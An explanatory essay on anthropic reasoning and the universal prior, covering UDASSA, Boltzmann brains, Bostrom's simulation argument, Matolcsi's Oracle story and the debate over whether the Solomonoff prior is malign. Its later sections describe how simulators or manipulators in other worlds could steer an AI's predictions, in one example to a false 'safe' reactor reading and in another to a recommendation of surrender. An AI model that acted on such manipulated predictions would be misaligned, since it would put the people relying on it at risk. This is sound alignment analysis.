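Dai (2007), in *against UD+ASSA, part 2*, turns to the universal prior itself. There are infinitely many universal machines, and Dai can't imagine what would justify choosing one as the objective standard. A prior over programs also rules out too much, because computable structures are only a small part of mathematics. Dai tried a prior over descriptions in set theory instead, but still faced the questions of which formal theory to use and what it left out. Dai eventually decided that no objective measure was needed, because if we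 choose actions by their effects on outcomes, the weights can express how much we care about each outcome. *UDASSA*, a wiki page on the idea's history, quotes Dai as having given up the idea in favour of updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses the best overall policy instead of first working out which observer it is.

Dai also warned that an AI built to use UDASSA could never believe in anything non-computable. Finney (2005), in *Problems with the Universal Distribution*, had already discussed Dai's example of a device that solves Turing's halting problem. The universal prior gives such a device zero probability, so no evidence could convince the AI that it had found one. Bruno Marchal, another member of the mailing list, replied that even a simple formal theory of arithmetic can prove that non-computable things exist. That is true, but proving theorems about such things does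 not give them any weight in the prior.

### Random quantum results

Another objection is that the universal prior assigns too much probability to orderly sequences. *Born probabilities vs. the universal prior* describes an observer who has seen a million quantum coin flips with no pattern in them. According to physics, every sequence of the next thousand flips is equally likely. Under the universal prior, a thousand heads is far more probable than any typical sequence, because it takes so few bits to describe. The million earlier results don't change this, since every program has to list them anyway. But real quantum coins show no such bias toward heads.

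The usual reply is that a program that switches to heads must specify when to switch. Specifying a typical flip number near a million takes about 20 bits, so a run of a thousand heads starting there gets a probability of around one in a million. This is far more than its physical probability of 2^(−1,000), but there are so many patternless sequences that together they still get nearly all the probability. By dominance, an AI that uses the universal prior also loses only a limited number of bits in total to one that knows the coin is fair, however many flips it watches.

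As with the warning lamp, the AI would be more wary at flips whose numbers have unusually short descriptions. The reply also assumes that programs cannot specify the current moment in just a few bits. If they could, the exception would take the same few bits at every flip, and the AI would always expect the pattern to change. Programs that print the whole stream from the beginning cannot do this, though a pointer to a single observer-moment comes closer.

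In the discussion of an earlier version, *born rule or universal prior*, Dai asked what an observer should believe instead after seeing the coin stay random. If the answer is a mixture of the universal prior and fair coin flips, that mixture is itself a universal prior. The post's author eventually agreed that the objection fails. He had mistakenly pictured the prior as a mixture of programs that all print infinite strings, with no way for the weights of the many random continuations to add up.

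The remaining question is why quantum probabilities have the values they do. Physicists calculate them by squaring the size of the number that the wavefunction assigns to each result, a method called the Born rule. Under UDASSA this rule becomes part of the pointer, and Christiano suggests it is the shortest rule available. The squares keep the same total as the wavefunction changes, so a program has to scale them only once, whereas it would have to rescale the unsquared sizes at every moment. This is a reason to prefer the Born rule to one alternative, but not a derivation of it, and Christiano says the rule is no less mysterious than any other law of physics.

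### Boltzmann brains

In the standard cosmological model, if empty space is completely stable, the universe will expand for ever and thin out until it is almost empty. Its temperature will still be slightly above zero, at about 2 × 10^(−34) electronvolts. At any temperature above zero, matter can occasionally come together by chance in any arrangement, including a brain with a full set of false memories. The probability of a fluctuation of energy E at temperature T is proportional to e^(−E/T), which is about one in 2^(6 × 10^69) for a 1.4-kilogram brain. But the nearly empty universe lasts for ever, so these Boltzmann brains would eventually outnumber ordinary observers by any factor, however large.

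Some brains formed by random fluctuations would have exactly your present memories. Chance could also assemble a computer that contains the AI's program and the camera's file. Nearly all such brains and computers would dissolve almost at once, so an AI that believed it was one of them should expect the next frame to be noise. Its memories of orderly earlier frames wouldn't be evidence against this, because the fluctuation would have produced those memories too.

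Whether this matters depends on whether we should reason as typical observers. Azhar and colleagues think we should, and borrow an example from Vilenkin. Everyone at a conference wears a hat, 80% of the hats are white, and each person bets on the colour of their own hat without seeing it. If they all assume they are typical and bet on white, 80% of them win. Over 20 such conferences, 99.7% of people come out ahead, compared with about half if they bet at random.

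Hartle and Srednicki object that nobody selected us at random from a set of observers. They think we know only that at least one region of the universe contains our data. Azhar and colleagues answer with a thought experiment in which five clones wake in rooms numbered by order of creation, and each clone also gets a number from a random draw. Bets on the room numbers pay off exactly as often as bets on the drawn numbers, even though no random process assigned the rooms.

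Their reply is convincing about bets, and relying only on the existence of our data has a further problem. In a large enough universe, some laboratory will get any given result by accident, whichever theory is true. *Boltzmann babies in the proper time measure* (2007) concludes that Hartle and Srednicki's approach would end experimental science, and that building a second laboratory would be a bad idea because it would make the results from each less conclusive. *Apocalypse Now?* (2016) claims that you can confirm your typicality in minutes by comparing your personal data with the world's population. That comparison is good evidence about how typical your blood type is, but much weaker evidence about how typical you are among observers in other parts of the universe.

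If we do reason as typical observers, a theory in which Boltzmann brains dominate implies that we are almost certainly Boltzmann brains. Page took this as a sign that our vacuum must decay within billions of years. But a Boltzmann brain has no reason to trust its memories or reasoning, including the reasoning that led it to the theory, so Azhar and colleagues conclude more cautiously that there is no logically sound way to show that such a theory is false. They still reject it, because nobody could use it to do science. That is a sensible policy for physicists, but it doesn't determine what probability an AI should give the next frame.

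In *Science in a Very Large Universe* (2009), Hartle and Srednicki keep the theory but don't assume that we are typical. They instead add a separate assumption about where we are likely to be among all the places with our data, and test it together with the theory. If this assumption gives weight only to places soon after a Big Bang, we are probably ordinary observers and the theory makes useful predictions again. *Three Aspects of Typicality in Multiverse Cosmology* (2016) explains that this lets us reject typicality without rejecting the cosmology. The danger is that we can choose the assumption after seeing the data. Azhar and colleagues point out that a theory could then "predict" a temperature of 5 degrees for the cosmic background radiation if someone somewhere measures that value and we assume we are there.

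UDASSA supplies an assumption of this kind, but fixes it before any data arrive. If the pointers are coordinates, the weights add up to at most 1 even in an infinite universe, because later times generally take more bits to specify. If only about one place in 2^(6 × 10^69) produces a brain, all the Boltzmann brains together should get roughly that share of the weight. Leaving quantum branches aside, a single observer on Earth gets far more, about 2^(−820). Census numbers give less protection because they skip the empty stretches between brains. In that case, the brains are penalized because random bits rarely match an orderly file, as with the dust clouds.

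This is UDASSA's most attractive result. It holds whatever the finer details of the pointer, but it requires a reasonable universal machine, because a machine with a very short instruction for some particular fluctuation could reverse the result.

Müller reaches a similar answer without pointers. In his theory only the observer's present state matters, so it makes no difference how many copies of that state exist or whether most of them are floating in empty space. An AI with a long and orderly file should expect another orderly frame. But this will not reassure anyone who thinks there is a further fact about which copy the AI is, and that the copies in empty space are about to dissolve.

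## Whether the agent is in a simulation

Boltzmann brains share an ordinary observer's memories only by accident, so a prior based on counting bits gives them very little weight. But someone running a computer simulation can reproduce those memories on purpose. The best-known argument for taking seriously the possibility that we are in a simulation relies on counting observers, and gives quite different results when an AI counts bits instead.

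### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, assumes that a computer would be conscious if it reproduced a brain's computations in enough detail, for instance down to individual synapses. He estimates that a brain performs 10^14 to 10^17 operations a second, and that simulating the mental lives of all humans so far would take 10^33 to 10^36 operations. (Multiplying his figures gives about ten times as much, which makes no difference to the argument.) A computer with the mass of a large planet might perform 10^42 operations a second, so it could simulate all of human mental history in one second with a millionth of its power. Simulating the surroundings would add little computation, because the simulators could leave out microscopic details until somebody looked.

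Bostrom calls a civilization posthuman once it has this kind of technology. Let f_P be the fraction of civilizations like ours that become posthuman, f_I the fraction of those that want to simulate their ancestors, and N the average number of simulations that each interested civilization runs. The fraction of people with experiences like ours who live in simulations is then

f_sim = (f_P × f_I × N) / (f_P × f_I × N + 1)

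If 1% of civilizations become posthuman, 1% of those are interested in simulating their ancestors, and each interested civilization runs a million simulations, there are 100 simulations for every real civilization. Then f_sim, the fraction of people with experiences like ours who are in a simulation, is 99%. Each interested civilization could run far more than a million. Bostrom therefore concludes that at least one of three things is true: almost no civilizations become posthuman, almost no posthuman civilizations run such simulations, or almost everyone with experiences like ours is in a simulation.

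To draw a conclusion about yourself from the third possibility, you need one more premise, a principle of indifference. If you know that a fraction x of people like you are in simulations, and nothing in your experience suggests which group you belong to, your probability of being in one should be x. Bostrom compares this to a DNA sequence that a fraction x of people carry and that has no noticeable effects. Without a test, your probability of carrying it should also be x.

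Bostrom suggests dividing our credence roughly evenly among the three possibilities rather than concluding that we are in a simulation. In *The Simulation Argument*, his annotated list of the debate, he still says that we lack grounds for eliminating any of them. The list also records a bug in the original argument, reported in 2011 along with two patches that keep the conclusion.

### Objections to the argument

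Some critics doubt that the simulations are possible. In 2025 the astrophysicist Franco Vazza argued that a universe like ours could not supply the computation needed to simulate a similar universe. *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis* replies that this doesn't address Bostrom's premise. That seems right, since Bostrom himself called it "obviously infeasible" to simulate the whole universe down to the quantum level. His argument needs only enough detail to keep the inhabitants from noticing anything odd. According to a reply by Chalmers (2024), the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith questions whether a computer could reproduce a human mind at all, a doubt that is harder to settle.

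Others think that civilizations would choose not to run simulations. Harris's *The simulation argument reconsidered* builds on a warning that anyone who creates simulations risks having their own world shut down, perhaps because simulations within simulations would use too much computing power. Bostrom answers that this would keep f_sim low only if nearly all civilizations abstained. For example, if every civilization became posthuman and only one in ten million ran simulations, but each of those ran a billion, f_sim would still be 99%.

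The philosopher Brian Weatherson accepts that most people like us are in simulations but rejects the inference that we probably are too. He examines four readings of the indifference principle and finds that none supports this inference. In *The simulation argument*, Bostrom (2005) replies that Weatherson misinterprets the principle, which applies only to the question of which observer you are, and only when you have no evidence about it.

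Jonathan Birch and Lyle Crawford separately developed a further objection, that the argument undermines itself. Our evidence about computing power comes from the world we see. If that world is a simulation, we may learn nothing from it about the world outside, where the simulators' computers are. Thomas (2024), in *Simulation Expectation*, repairs the argument by first supposing that you are not in a simulation, so that you can trust your evidence. Suppose that, if you are not in a simulation, there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that our descendants will run simulations containing a million people like us for every real one. The expected ratio of simulated to real people is then 1,000, and Thomas proves that the odds that you are simulated are at least as high as this ratio.

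The conclusion depends on whether one in a thousand is still the right estimate once you suppose that you are real. If it was your estimate beforehand, self-sampling would cut it to about one in a billion, because hardly anyone in a world with so many simulations is real. The expected ratio of simulated to real agents would then be one to a thousand instead of a thousand to one. Self-indication would leave the estimate unchanged. The repair therefore answers the objection that the argument undermines itself, but its conclusion still depends on a disputed rule for self-location.

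### One simulation against a million

The indifference principle gives every observer in your situation the same probability, whereas the universal prior gives less to observers with longer pointers. Since a million is about 2^20, running a million simulations instead of one raises the probability of being in a simulation only as much as shortening the pointer by 20 bits would.

Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, points out that simulators might run just one simulation, at a place in their universe with a very short description. If the pointer to this simulation is 30 bits shorter than the pointer to an ordinary observer, the simulation has about a billion times the weight of that observer, and about a thousand times the combined weight of a million such observers.

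A universal prior gives Boltzmann brains so little weight that Ebtekar and colleagues see no reason to reject a cosmological theory for predicting too many of them. This argument doesn't extend to simulations, because simulators can copy the camera's file exactly and then choose where to put it.

### Three hypotheses about the camera

The AI at the power station might consider three hypotheses. In the first, the camera is an ordinary camera in an ordinary world. In the second, someone is simulating that whole world, including the engineers and the reactor. In the third, someone is simulating only the AI's inputs, and there is no power station. To keep the physical laws the same for all three, suppose the simulators live in a distant part of our own universe. The bit lengths and numbers of copies below are illustrative.

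| Hypothesis | Laws and starting conditions | Bridge rule | Total | Places where the AI runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary world | 16,000 bits | 2,800 bits | 18,800 bits | 1 |
| Full simulation | 16,000 bits | 4,300 bits | 20,300 bits | 1,000 |
| Simulation of the inputs alone | 16,000 bits | 2,700 bits | 18,700 bits | 1,000,000 |

The full simulation has the longest bridge rule. Its program has to find the simulators' computer, decode the simulated world from the computer's memory, and then find the camera inside that world. The simulation of the inputs needs no description of a camera, because the simulators have already computed the file. In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy suggests that the simulators might write the file into something like the spins of electrons, which have a much shorter description in basic physics than pixels do. Her example is a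 saving of 100 bits, which the table also uses.

When simplicity is measured over observations, the simulation of the inputs has 2^100 (about 10^30) times the weight of the ordinary world, and the full simulation has 2^(−1,500) times that weight. The number of copies hardly matters, since a thousand full simulations gain at most 10 bits over one.

Simplicity over laws gives all three hypotheses the same score because they describe different places in a single world, so their relative probabilities depend on the fixed rule for locating the agent. If this rule gives every copy of the AI an equal share, the probability that the AI is in a simulation of its inputs alone is 99.9%. This is Bostrom's reasoning applied to copies of an AI.

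If the simulators lived in a universe with different laws, the weights under simplicity over laws would also depend on the lengths of the two sets of laws. A universe whose laws were 100 bits shorter would start with 2^100 times the weight of ours, and the fixed rule would determine how much of that weight went to places where someone was simulating our AI.

Neither measure excludes simulations, but simulators would have to do different things to increase a simulation's weight under each. Under simplicity over observations, they could run a single simulation in a place that is easy to specify. Location makes no difference under simplicity over laws with equal shares, so they would have to run a large number of copies.

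To predict the gauge, the AI doesn't need to distinguish an ordinary world from a full simulation that nobody interferes with, because the next frame is the same in both. The dangerous hypothesis is that only the AI's inputs are simulated, because the simulators would then decide what the next frame shows.

### Matolcsi's Oracle

Matolcsi illustrates the danger with a story that doesn't depend on the universal prior. Humanity has built a superintelligent Oracle that always tries to predict honestly. A neighbouring alien civilization demands territory, and the humans must decide whether to fight or give in. For each choice, they ask the Oracle how likely their President is to approve of the decision ten years later. By any normal calculation, the humans would win the war and the President would be pleased.

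The Oracle, however, considers whether it is in a simulation. A short simulation of only an Oracle and its inputs takes little compute, so there could be millions of them for every real crisis, and the Oracle concludes that it is probably in one. The most natural reason to run such simulations is to influence Oracles in real worlds. The Oracle works out which civilizations are likely to do this and finds that the aliens' values are more common among them than human values. The simulators will therefore probably show it a satisfied President if it recommends surrender and a dissatisfied one if it recommends war. So it predicts that surrender will please the President and recommends it, but the crisis is real, and the humans give up their planets.

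Some readers replied that the Oracle cannot know what the simulators want, so the possible motives should cancel out. Matolcsi answers that all possible simulators would like us to hand power to an AI that works out the distribution of simulators' values and then serves those values. Because they share this interest, their motives do not cancel completely. It is less clear that an Oracle could learn enough about unknown civilizations to favour the aliens in a border dispute, and Matolcsi calls that part of the argument speculative.

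While aliens take over a border planet and enslave his family, a farmer objects to the Oracle's reasoning. He asks why anyone would simulate a poor farmer's life in great detail just to influence Oracles. The Oracle agrees that this would be a valid point if he existed outside the one sentence it has heard him speak, but it thinks he does not.

Both can be reasoning correctly, as the numbers in the table show. Suppose the Oracle runs once in the real world, in 1,000 full simulations and in a million simulations of its inputs alone. If it counts copies, it is 99.9% sure that only its inputs exist. The farmer can rule out that hypothesis because he exists only in the real world and the 1,000 full simulations. They could agree on how many simulations of each kind exist and still disagree about what will happen next.

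This reasoning also applies more strongly to an AI than to a person. A full simulation contains about 100 billion people, so Bostrom calculates that simulations of a single mind would have to be about 100 billion times as numerous as full ones before most simulated people were in them. But a full simulation may contain only one copy of a particular AI, so most copies of that AI would be in simulations of its inputs as soon as those simulations outnumbered full ones.

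### A failure of agreement

Kosoy describes the same kind of disagreement as a failure of Aumann agreement. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two Bayesian reasoners with the same prior must assign the same probability to an event if each knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end. This holds even if they started with different evidence.

Cartesian agents don't satisfy the theorem's condition, because each has a prior over its own stream of observations. In the table, the AI's prior favours the simulation of its inputs because the simulators put a copy of the camera's file in a convenient place. They made no copy of what an engineer sees. An engineer who used the same formula and the same universal machine would therefore get no 100-bit saving from a simulation, and would believe that the power station is real.

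Describing the reactor to the AI might not help the engineer, because the description reaches the AI as more bits in its file, and simulators could have written those too. The farmer's plea fails for the same reason.

In the 2022 interview, Kosoy conjectured, but had not proved, that infra-Bayesian physicalism would restore agreement. In this theory, hypotheses describe the world from no particular agent's point of view, so two agents in the same universe could start from the same prior. Kosoy expected that some version of Aumann's theorem would then hold, ruling out this kind of disagreement.

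The Oracle's story suggests that such a theorem would need more than a shared prior over worlds. The Oracle and the farmer already agree about which simulations exist. They disagree because each asks what will happen to "me", and "me" refers to a different set of places for each of them. A shared prior could make them agree on whether the real President would approve of surrender. But if the Oracle kept predicting its own next observations, its answer would still be wrong for the humans.

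### Weighing outcomes by what depends on them

Matolcsi thinks the humans' biggest mistake was to ask for a probability. Even if the Oracle accepted that the humans exist, it could still reasonably conclude that they were all in a simulation together, because simulating everyone on Earth would take few resources compared with those of a whole universe. The Oracle should instead weigh each possible situation by how much depends on the decision there.

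Suppose there is one real crisis and a million simulated ones, and the real decision affects a billion times as much as each simulated one. The real case then counts for a thousand times as much as all the simulations together, so the Oracle should advise the humans as if they were real. At the power station, a false prediction of "safe" could kill people if the reactor exists, but may harm nobody if only the AI's inputs exist.

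He applies the same reasoning to himself. Few people spend much time thinking about the simulation hypothesis, but simulators might be especially interested in those who do, so he considers it likely that he is in a small simulation while writing about it. When he is relaxing on a beach, he puts the probability below one half. At his desk, he thinks there is "a decent chance" that he will see a message of thanks in the sky before the simulators shut him down. Yet he would refuse a $100 bet on seeing it, because the money would be worthless to him if he won.

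This approach prevents simulators from swaying the AI merely by running many copies that take little compute, but it still needs a prior. One commenter objects that we can't calculate how much depends on a decision without probabilities for the different worlds. The problem is severe when simplicity is measured over observations. In the table, the simulation of the inputs is favored by about 10^30 to 1, so a billionfold difference in importance would not overcome it. The AI can ignore this hypothesis only if nothing depends on its answer in the simulation.

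Simulations can also matter because, as Matolcsi acknowledges, a civilization with a huge universe could run very large ones or reward their inhabitants in the world outside. He considers responding to such offers a fair deal, not manipulation, and assumes that real worlds matter much more overall. But anyone who can describe large enough stakes can manipulate an AI that multiplies probabilities by stakes. Another commenter gives the example of a stranger who demands $5 and threatens to simulate endless torture if you refuse.

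The remedy also requires the AI to care about the right things. An agent that cares only about its own future experiences has no reason to discount a simulation because it is small, and Matolcsi says he has no really good answer for people who want to be selfish. An AI trained only to make accurate predictions has a similar problem, since a correct answer counts the same inside a simulation as outside it. One reader suggests designing the Oracle to care only about giving accurate answers to its makers in the real world. That would solve the problem if the designers could specify such a goal, but doing so is much harder than specifying a score for predicting the next bit.

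If the universe is infinite, the total of what depends on a decision may be infinite for every choice. Matolcsi's provisional solution is to give more weight to moments with shorter descriptions, as UDASSA does, although he finds the idea "very wacky". With these weights, one simulation in an easily described place can again outweigh a million observers, and the weights now affect what matters as well as what is probable.

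### What Müller's theory predicts

Müller rejects Bostrom's final step for a different reason. In his theory, you are your present state and not any one of its copies, so you can ask only what you will experience next, and it is a mistake to ask whether you are "really" in a simulation. Because you have seen only ordinary life so far, you should expect more of it, and not that the Moon will vanish and a laughing creature will appear in its place and announce that it created you.

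In this theory, a simulation differs from an ordinary world only if information enters it from outside. If a simulation runs by itself, its inhabitants' experiences follow from its program, and it is equally correct to treat that program as a world of its own. An ordinary world and a perfect, isolated simulation of it are therefore the same hypothesis.

Suppose you have been watching Charlie, who lives in an isolated simulation on your desk, and you switch the computer off. According to Müller, Charlie's experiences continue almost exactly as before, because the probabilities of what she experiences next depend on her own state and not on your computer. If you instead put a giant pink rabbit next to her house, the figure on your screen will react with astonishment, but Charlie herself will probably stay in a world without the rabbit, since that world has a shorter description. Müller now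 calls such a figure a probabilistic changeling (his earlier term was probabilistic zombie).

In *Law without law*, Müller concludes from this that running an isolated simulation in which someone suffers is no worse than watching a documentary about a war, because the program's consequences are mathematical facts whether or not anyone runs it. If the programmers communicate with the simulated person, however, their choices influence what she experiences, and he considers torturing her a real crime. Acting on the conclusion about isolated simulations would be reckless, because if the theory is wrong and running the program does create someone, the operators would be causing suffering that they thought they were only displaying.

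In *Realism about the external world* (McQueen and Müller, 2026), McQueen criticizes Müller's theory and Müller defends it. McQueen asks what the probabilities are probabilities of. If there are selves that move from one state to the next, a friend who made an unlikely move would leave you talking to an empty shell. If there are no such selves, it is unclear what the probabilities apply to. Müller answers that physicists use quantum probabilities successfully without agreeing on what they mean, but he accepts that the question needs more work. Physicists can test quantum predictions by repeating an experiment in public, but Müller's predictions about private experience generally can't be tested that way.

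The two also agree that how an agent should predict when it can access only part of its own state is an open question. A brain in a vat might consciously remember an ordinary life while other parts of its state carried traces of the vat. Universal induction from the whole state would then predict something quite different from what the brain expects. Müller accepts that such deceptive states are possible and says his theory doesn't require them to be unlikely.

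Müller's reassurance about simulations depends on interference making a program longer. In the table, the simulation of the AI's inputs has the shorter program, and universal induction could predict the frame that its simulators choose to show. Müller's law would then make that frame the AI's probable next experience, not a mistaken forecast. The engineers would see the machine in the control room make a false prediction and then receive an ordinary frame, but by Müller's reasoning that machine would have become a changeling.

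## The argument that the universal prior can be manipulated

In a 2016 blog post, Paul Christiano argued that agents in other worlds could take control of an AI's predictions if the AI used the universal prior. They would only have to copy the AI's observations into a place in their own world that a short program could read, and would not need to send anything into the AI's world. If he is right, the universal prior is malign, meaning that it gives large weight to hypotheses containing agents who shape its predictions for their own ends. LessWrong's *Malign Prior Arguments*, an index of the debate that followed, lists ten posts from 2018 to 2025 on the argument and its variations.

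At the power station, the manipulation would start with a program that contributes to the prior and computes a world quite unlike ours. Its inhabitants work out that an AI somewhere is predicting a camera's file, and they write that file, bit by bit, in the part of their world that the program prints as output. For years every bit matches what the camera records, so the AI doesn't rule the program out. When the gauge nears the red line, the inhabitants write frames that show a safe reading. The AI predicts "safe", and the engineers leave the reactor running.

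Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* uses an analogy to explain how such a roundabout program could be the shortest one. The analogy involves a version of the programming language Python that deletes every letter of a command unless the programmer types it ten times in a row. Python's exec command runs any text in quotation marks as a program, so the shortest way to write almost anything long in the new language is to type "exec" with each letter repeated ten times, followed by an ordinary Python program in quotation marks. Nearly every short program would therefore bypass any safety feature built into the new language. The physics of another world might be a similar shortcut for predicting what a camera records.

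The argument needs five premises:

1. Some short programs compute worlds in which intelligent agents evolve.
2. These agents can find and control the places in their world from which a short program would read its output.
3. A program that reads the camera's file from their world is shorter than the honest program, which simulates our world and finds the camera in it.
4. The agents can work out which predictions to influence and how, and they think it worth the effort.
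5. The AI, or the people who rely on it, will act on a false prediction before new data refute it.

### Premise 1: short programs contain agents

Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells, each alive or dead, and a fixed rule updates each cell based on how many of its neighbours are alive. Xu reports that programs implementing it take 6 to 96 bytes, depending on the programming language. He adds to the shortest 8 bytes for a starting pattern inside an eight-by-eight square and 2 bytes for an output rule, such as printing one particular cell at regular intervals. The total is 16 bytes, or 128 bits, though he considers anything from 10 to 1,000 bytes reasonable. Leaving aside programs that do nothing interesting, Christiano thinks agents of this kind might have more than a billionth of the prior's weight, which corresponds to less than 30 bits.

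The 6-byte figure is a fact about programming, but the 8-byte figure is a guess, because nobody has shown that so small a pattern ever leads to intelligent life. One reader doubted that a simple world could supply enough computing power for its inhabitants to simulate other worlds. Charlie Steiner, an AI alignment researcher, replied that a short program can run all other programs and so eventually carries out every computation. This makes the premise true in a weak sense, but the argument still needs a world that produces agents using few bits in total, including the bits needed to find them.

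Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, adds two requirements. The world has to produce intelligence without a definition of it in the program, because a program with such a definition could use it to find our AI directly. Intelligence also has to evolve fairly early, because late times usually take more bits to specify. Xu points out that a program could start reading at a time step whose number is enormous but has a very short description. That would give the agents plenty of time, if their civilization lasted until then.

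### Premise 2: finding where the output is read

A program that computes a world also needs an instruction for printing something about it. Christiano expects a civilization that has studied physics for a billion years to know the exact laws and starting conditions of its world. It could then list the ways of extracting bits from that world, rank them by the length of the instruction each one needs, and send its message through the simplest ones it can control.

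Michael Cohen, another AI researcher, objects that the inhabitants cannot know which instruction the program uses. A standard Turing machine computes on work tapes and writes its output on a separate tape that it never reads. Nothing on the output tape affects the inhabitants, so no experiment can tell them what is there. For example, a machine with ten internal states, two work tapes and an input tape has 80 output instructions. Each could write 0, write 1 or write nothing, which makes 3^80 possible sets of instructions, or about 127 bits of uncertainty. A conspicuous spot in the inhabitants' world has no special connection to the output, and for every machine that writes a 1 there is an equally probable machine that writes a 0.

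Christiano replies that many programs compute the manipulators' world and differ only in how they print. Only some of them need to print the camera's file, so the manipulators do not have to guess correctly about a single machine. Suppose they encode the file in a beam of light, with one frequency for 1 and another for 0. Some programs that read the beam will swap the two and print the file with every bit flipped. These programs fail on the first frame and drop out. The rest print the true file up to the critical moment and then the false frame. The manipulators therefore lose one bit by not knowing which frequency means 1, but this never makes them send the opposite message.

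The manipulators can also use many channels at once. Christiano suggests they could arrange star-sized clumps of matter, stage the most energetic collisions in the history of their universe, or build a quadrillion cameras. He compares these signals with an ordinary camera's file in a world that runs on the Game of Life. The file would be a pattern of magnetisation on a hard drive moving across the grid, so only a complicated program could read it. A much simpler program could read a message that the manipulators placed in successive states of a single cell.

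Cohen eventually conceded that writing a particular string somewhere in the world a program computes makes the program slightly more likely to print that string, because a program's output is usually simple relative to its world. He still thought the inhabitants' control would be extremely limited. But Christiano's argument requires only that a deliberate signal be a more probable source of output than an ordinary camera, which is itself very improbable.

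Xu considers two physical obstacles to manipulation. The first is that agents evolve late, so a program that starts printing at the beginning of time prints a long stretch of junk before anyone can interfere. The honest program has the same problem, because the camera was built billions of years after the Big Bang, so that program must also specify when to start. The second is that the simplest channels may be too fast to control. For example, perhaps no machine in the Game of Life can set a chosen cell at every step while simulating the Earth. The manipulators could work out the message beforehand and then broadcast it, or use the simplest channel that is slow enough for them to control.

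### Premise 3: whether the manipulators' program is shorter

The honest program has to specify, without explanation, that the data come from this machine in this place and not from a dust cloud. In the interview with Filan, Kosoy points out that the manipulators' program does explain the choice, because the manipulators copied the file they thought was worth attacking. They can also write the file in electron spins instead of pixels, which saved 100 bits in Kosoy's example.

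Steiner began a 2022 post expecting to show that the prior was not especially malign, but changed his mind after estimating the lengths of the programs involved. He considers a person who takes in ten million bits a second for 80 years, about 10^16 bits in total. The Earth contains about 10^51 electrons, so writing out its state would take far more bits than writing out everything the person ever saw. The honest program therefore has to simulate the whole universe from its simple beginning and then find the observer in it. The manipulators simulate many universes, look for anyone who is about to make a decision with the universal prior, and copy that person's data.

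Both programs have to single out our universe, which adds the same length to each. The honest program must also pick out one observer from everything in it, while the manipulators' program only has to specify which user of the prior they are imitating. The table below applies this comparison to the power station. It uses Hutter's 16,000 bits for physics, Xu's 128 bits for a Game of Life world, and two invented figures: 2,800 bits for the bridge rule and a trillion important uses of the prior in our universe.

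| Part of the program | Honest program | Manipulators in a Game of Life world | Manipulators in a different world as complex as ours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulators' world and output rule | 0 bits | 128 bits | 16,000 bits |
| Singling out our universe | 16,000 bits | 16,000 bits | 16,000 bits |
| Bridge rule to the camera's file | 2,800 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Choosing among a trillion uses of the prior | 0 bits | 40 bits | 40 bits |
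| Total | 18,800 bits | 16,168 bits | 32,040 bits |

The manipulators in the Game of Life beat the honest program by 2,632 bits, and those in the complex world lose by 13,240. With these figures, the premise holds only if some world with willing manipulators takes less than 2,760 bits, or 345 bytes. Xu's range of 10 to 1,000 bytes includes values above and below that threshold.

If AIs throughout the universe used the prior, the manipulators would have to choose among nearly as many streams as the honest program does, and they would lose much of their advantage. Steiner concludes that the prior is probably safe when everyone like you is using it, but untrustworthy when you are the first in your universe to make a crucial decision with it. He also allows that quantum branching could make the pointer much longer, perhaps 10^8 bits, but this should not help the manipulators much because they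 would have to specify the same random results.

Xu thinks the manipulators can save more bits by choosing which AIs and decisions to target. They can ignore every AI whose universal machine gives their own world a long description, since they could not influence it anyway. If between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a favourable machine, concentrating on those saves 20 to 30 bits. If only one decision in a thousand is important, targeting only the important ones saves another 10. Christiano calls this the anthropic update. The honest program can't save bits this way, because its laws of physics don't depend on which decisions matter to anyone.

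Cohen replies that a program could make the same selection without containing any agents. It would search through worlds for data on which somebody is about to base an important decision, and print those data. Since nobody inside the program would have a motive to deceive, it would have no reason to switch to false frames. He gave rough estimates of what each program would need beyond the costs they share:

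| Requirement | Manipulators | Direct search |
|---|---|---|
| Agents evolve | 18 bits | – |
| The program prints nothing before they are ready | 18 bits | – |
| They guess well about the output rule | 40 bits | – |
| They decide to imitate important data | 15 bits | – |
| They decide to make a false prediction later | 5 bits | – |
| A description of "important data" | – | 30 bits |
| Total | 96 bits | 30 bits |

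On these numbers, the harmless program has 2^66 times the weight of the manipulators. Christiano answered that a program could also look for anything that resembled a deliberate message, which he thought would be easier to define than an important decision. Cohen then lowered the 40 bits to 25. Christiano also thought that more civilizations would try than the one in a million implied by the 15 and 5 bits together. Removing those 20 bits as well would still leave the direct search 31 bits ahead. But Cohen's ranges are very wide, with 18 to 100 bits for the direct search alone, and neither derived a figure from an actual program, so the exchange doesn't settle the disagreement.

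The manipulators may not need simpler laws than ours. Wyeth quotes an accounting by Wei Dai in which both worlds have the same laws and differ only in their starting conditions. An advanced civilization in the other world builds a trillion full-scale physical replicas of our planet, with hidden nanobots that can alter crucial events. The length of each program is then

L(original) = L(laws) + L(our starting conditions) + L(pointer to our planet)

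L(replica) = L(laws) + L(their starting conditions) + L(pointer to the replica)

The civilization's technology and plans add nothing to the second length, because they develop from the starting conditions according to the laws. If the two totals are about equal, each replica has about the same weight as the original, and together the replicas outweigh it by a trillion to one. Dai adds that the argument also requires civilizations like ours to become simulators reasonably often. The argument is also weaker if the pointer has to include the replica's number in a list of a trillion, because this makes the pointer 40 bits longer and cancels the replicas' advantage in numbers.

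Dai argues that the replicas need not lose weight with every year in which nothing strange happens, because the simulators could stop each replica soon after interfering with it and use the computing power for a new one, based on a history without interference. Wyeth objects that a hypothesis about interference must also specify when it happens. Only about two million moments can have descriptions of 20 bits or fewer, so easily described moments become rare as the file grows, and the AI should eventually learn that it is not in a replica of this kind. But he concedes that description lengths grow very slowly, so the possibility of interference could affect the AI for many years, especially around important events.

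Wyeth at first rejected Christiano's argument. He reasoned that if the best method of prediction implies that we may be in a simulation, then we should believe it, and nobody has attacked anything. He changed his mind because the universal prior leaves out our knowledge that whatever makes predictions about our universe is part of it. An agent with this prior is surprised that its data come from a robot and not from the inside of a star, and the manipulators' hypothesis removes the surprise. Wyeth compares this to an argument for God, in which someone astonished to be a thinking being and not a rock might conclude that a thinking creator made the universe with them in mind.

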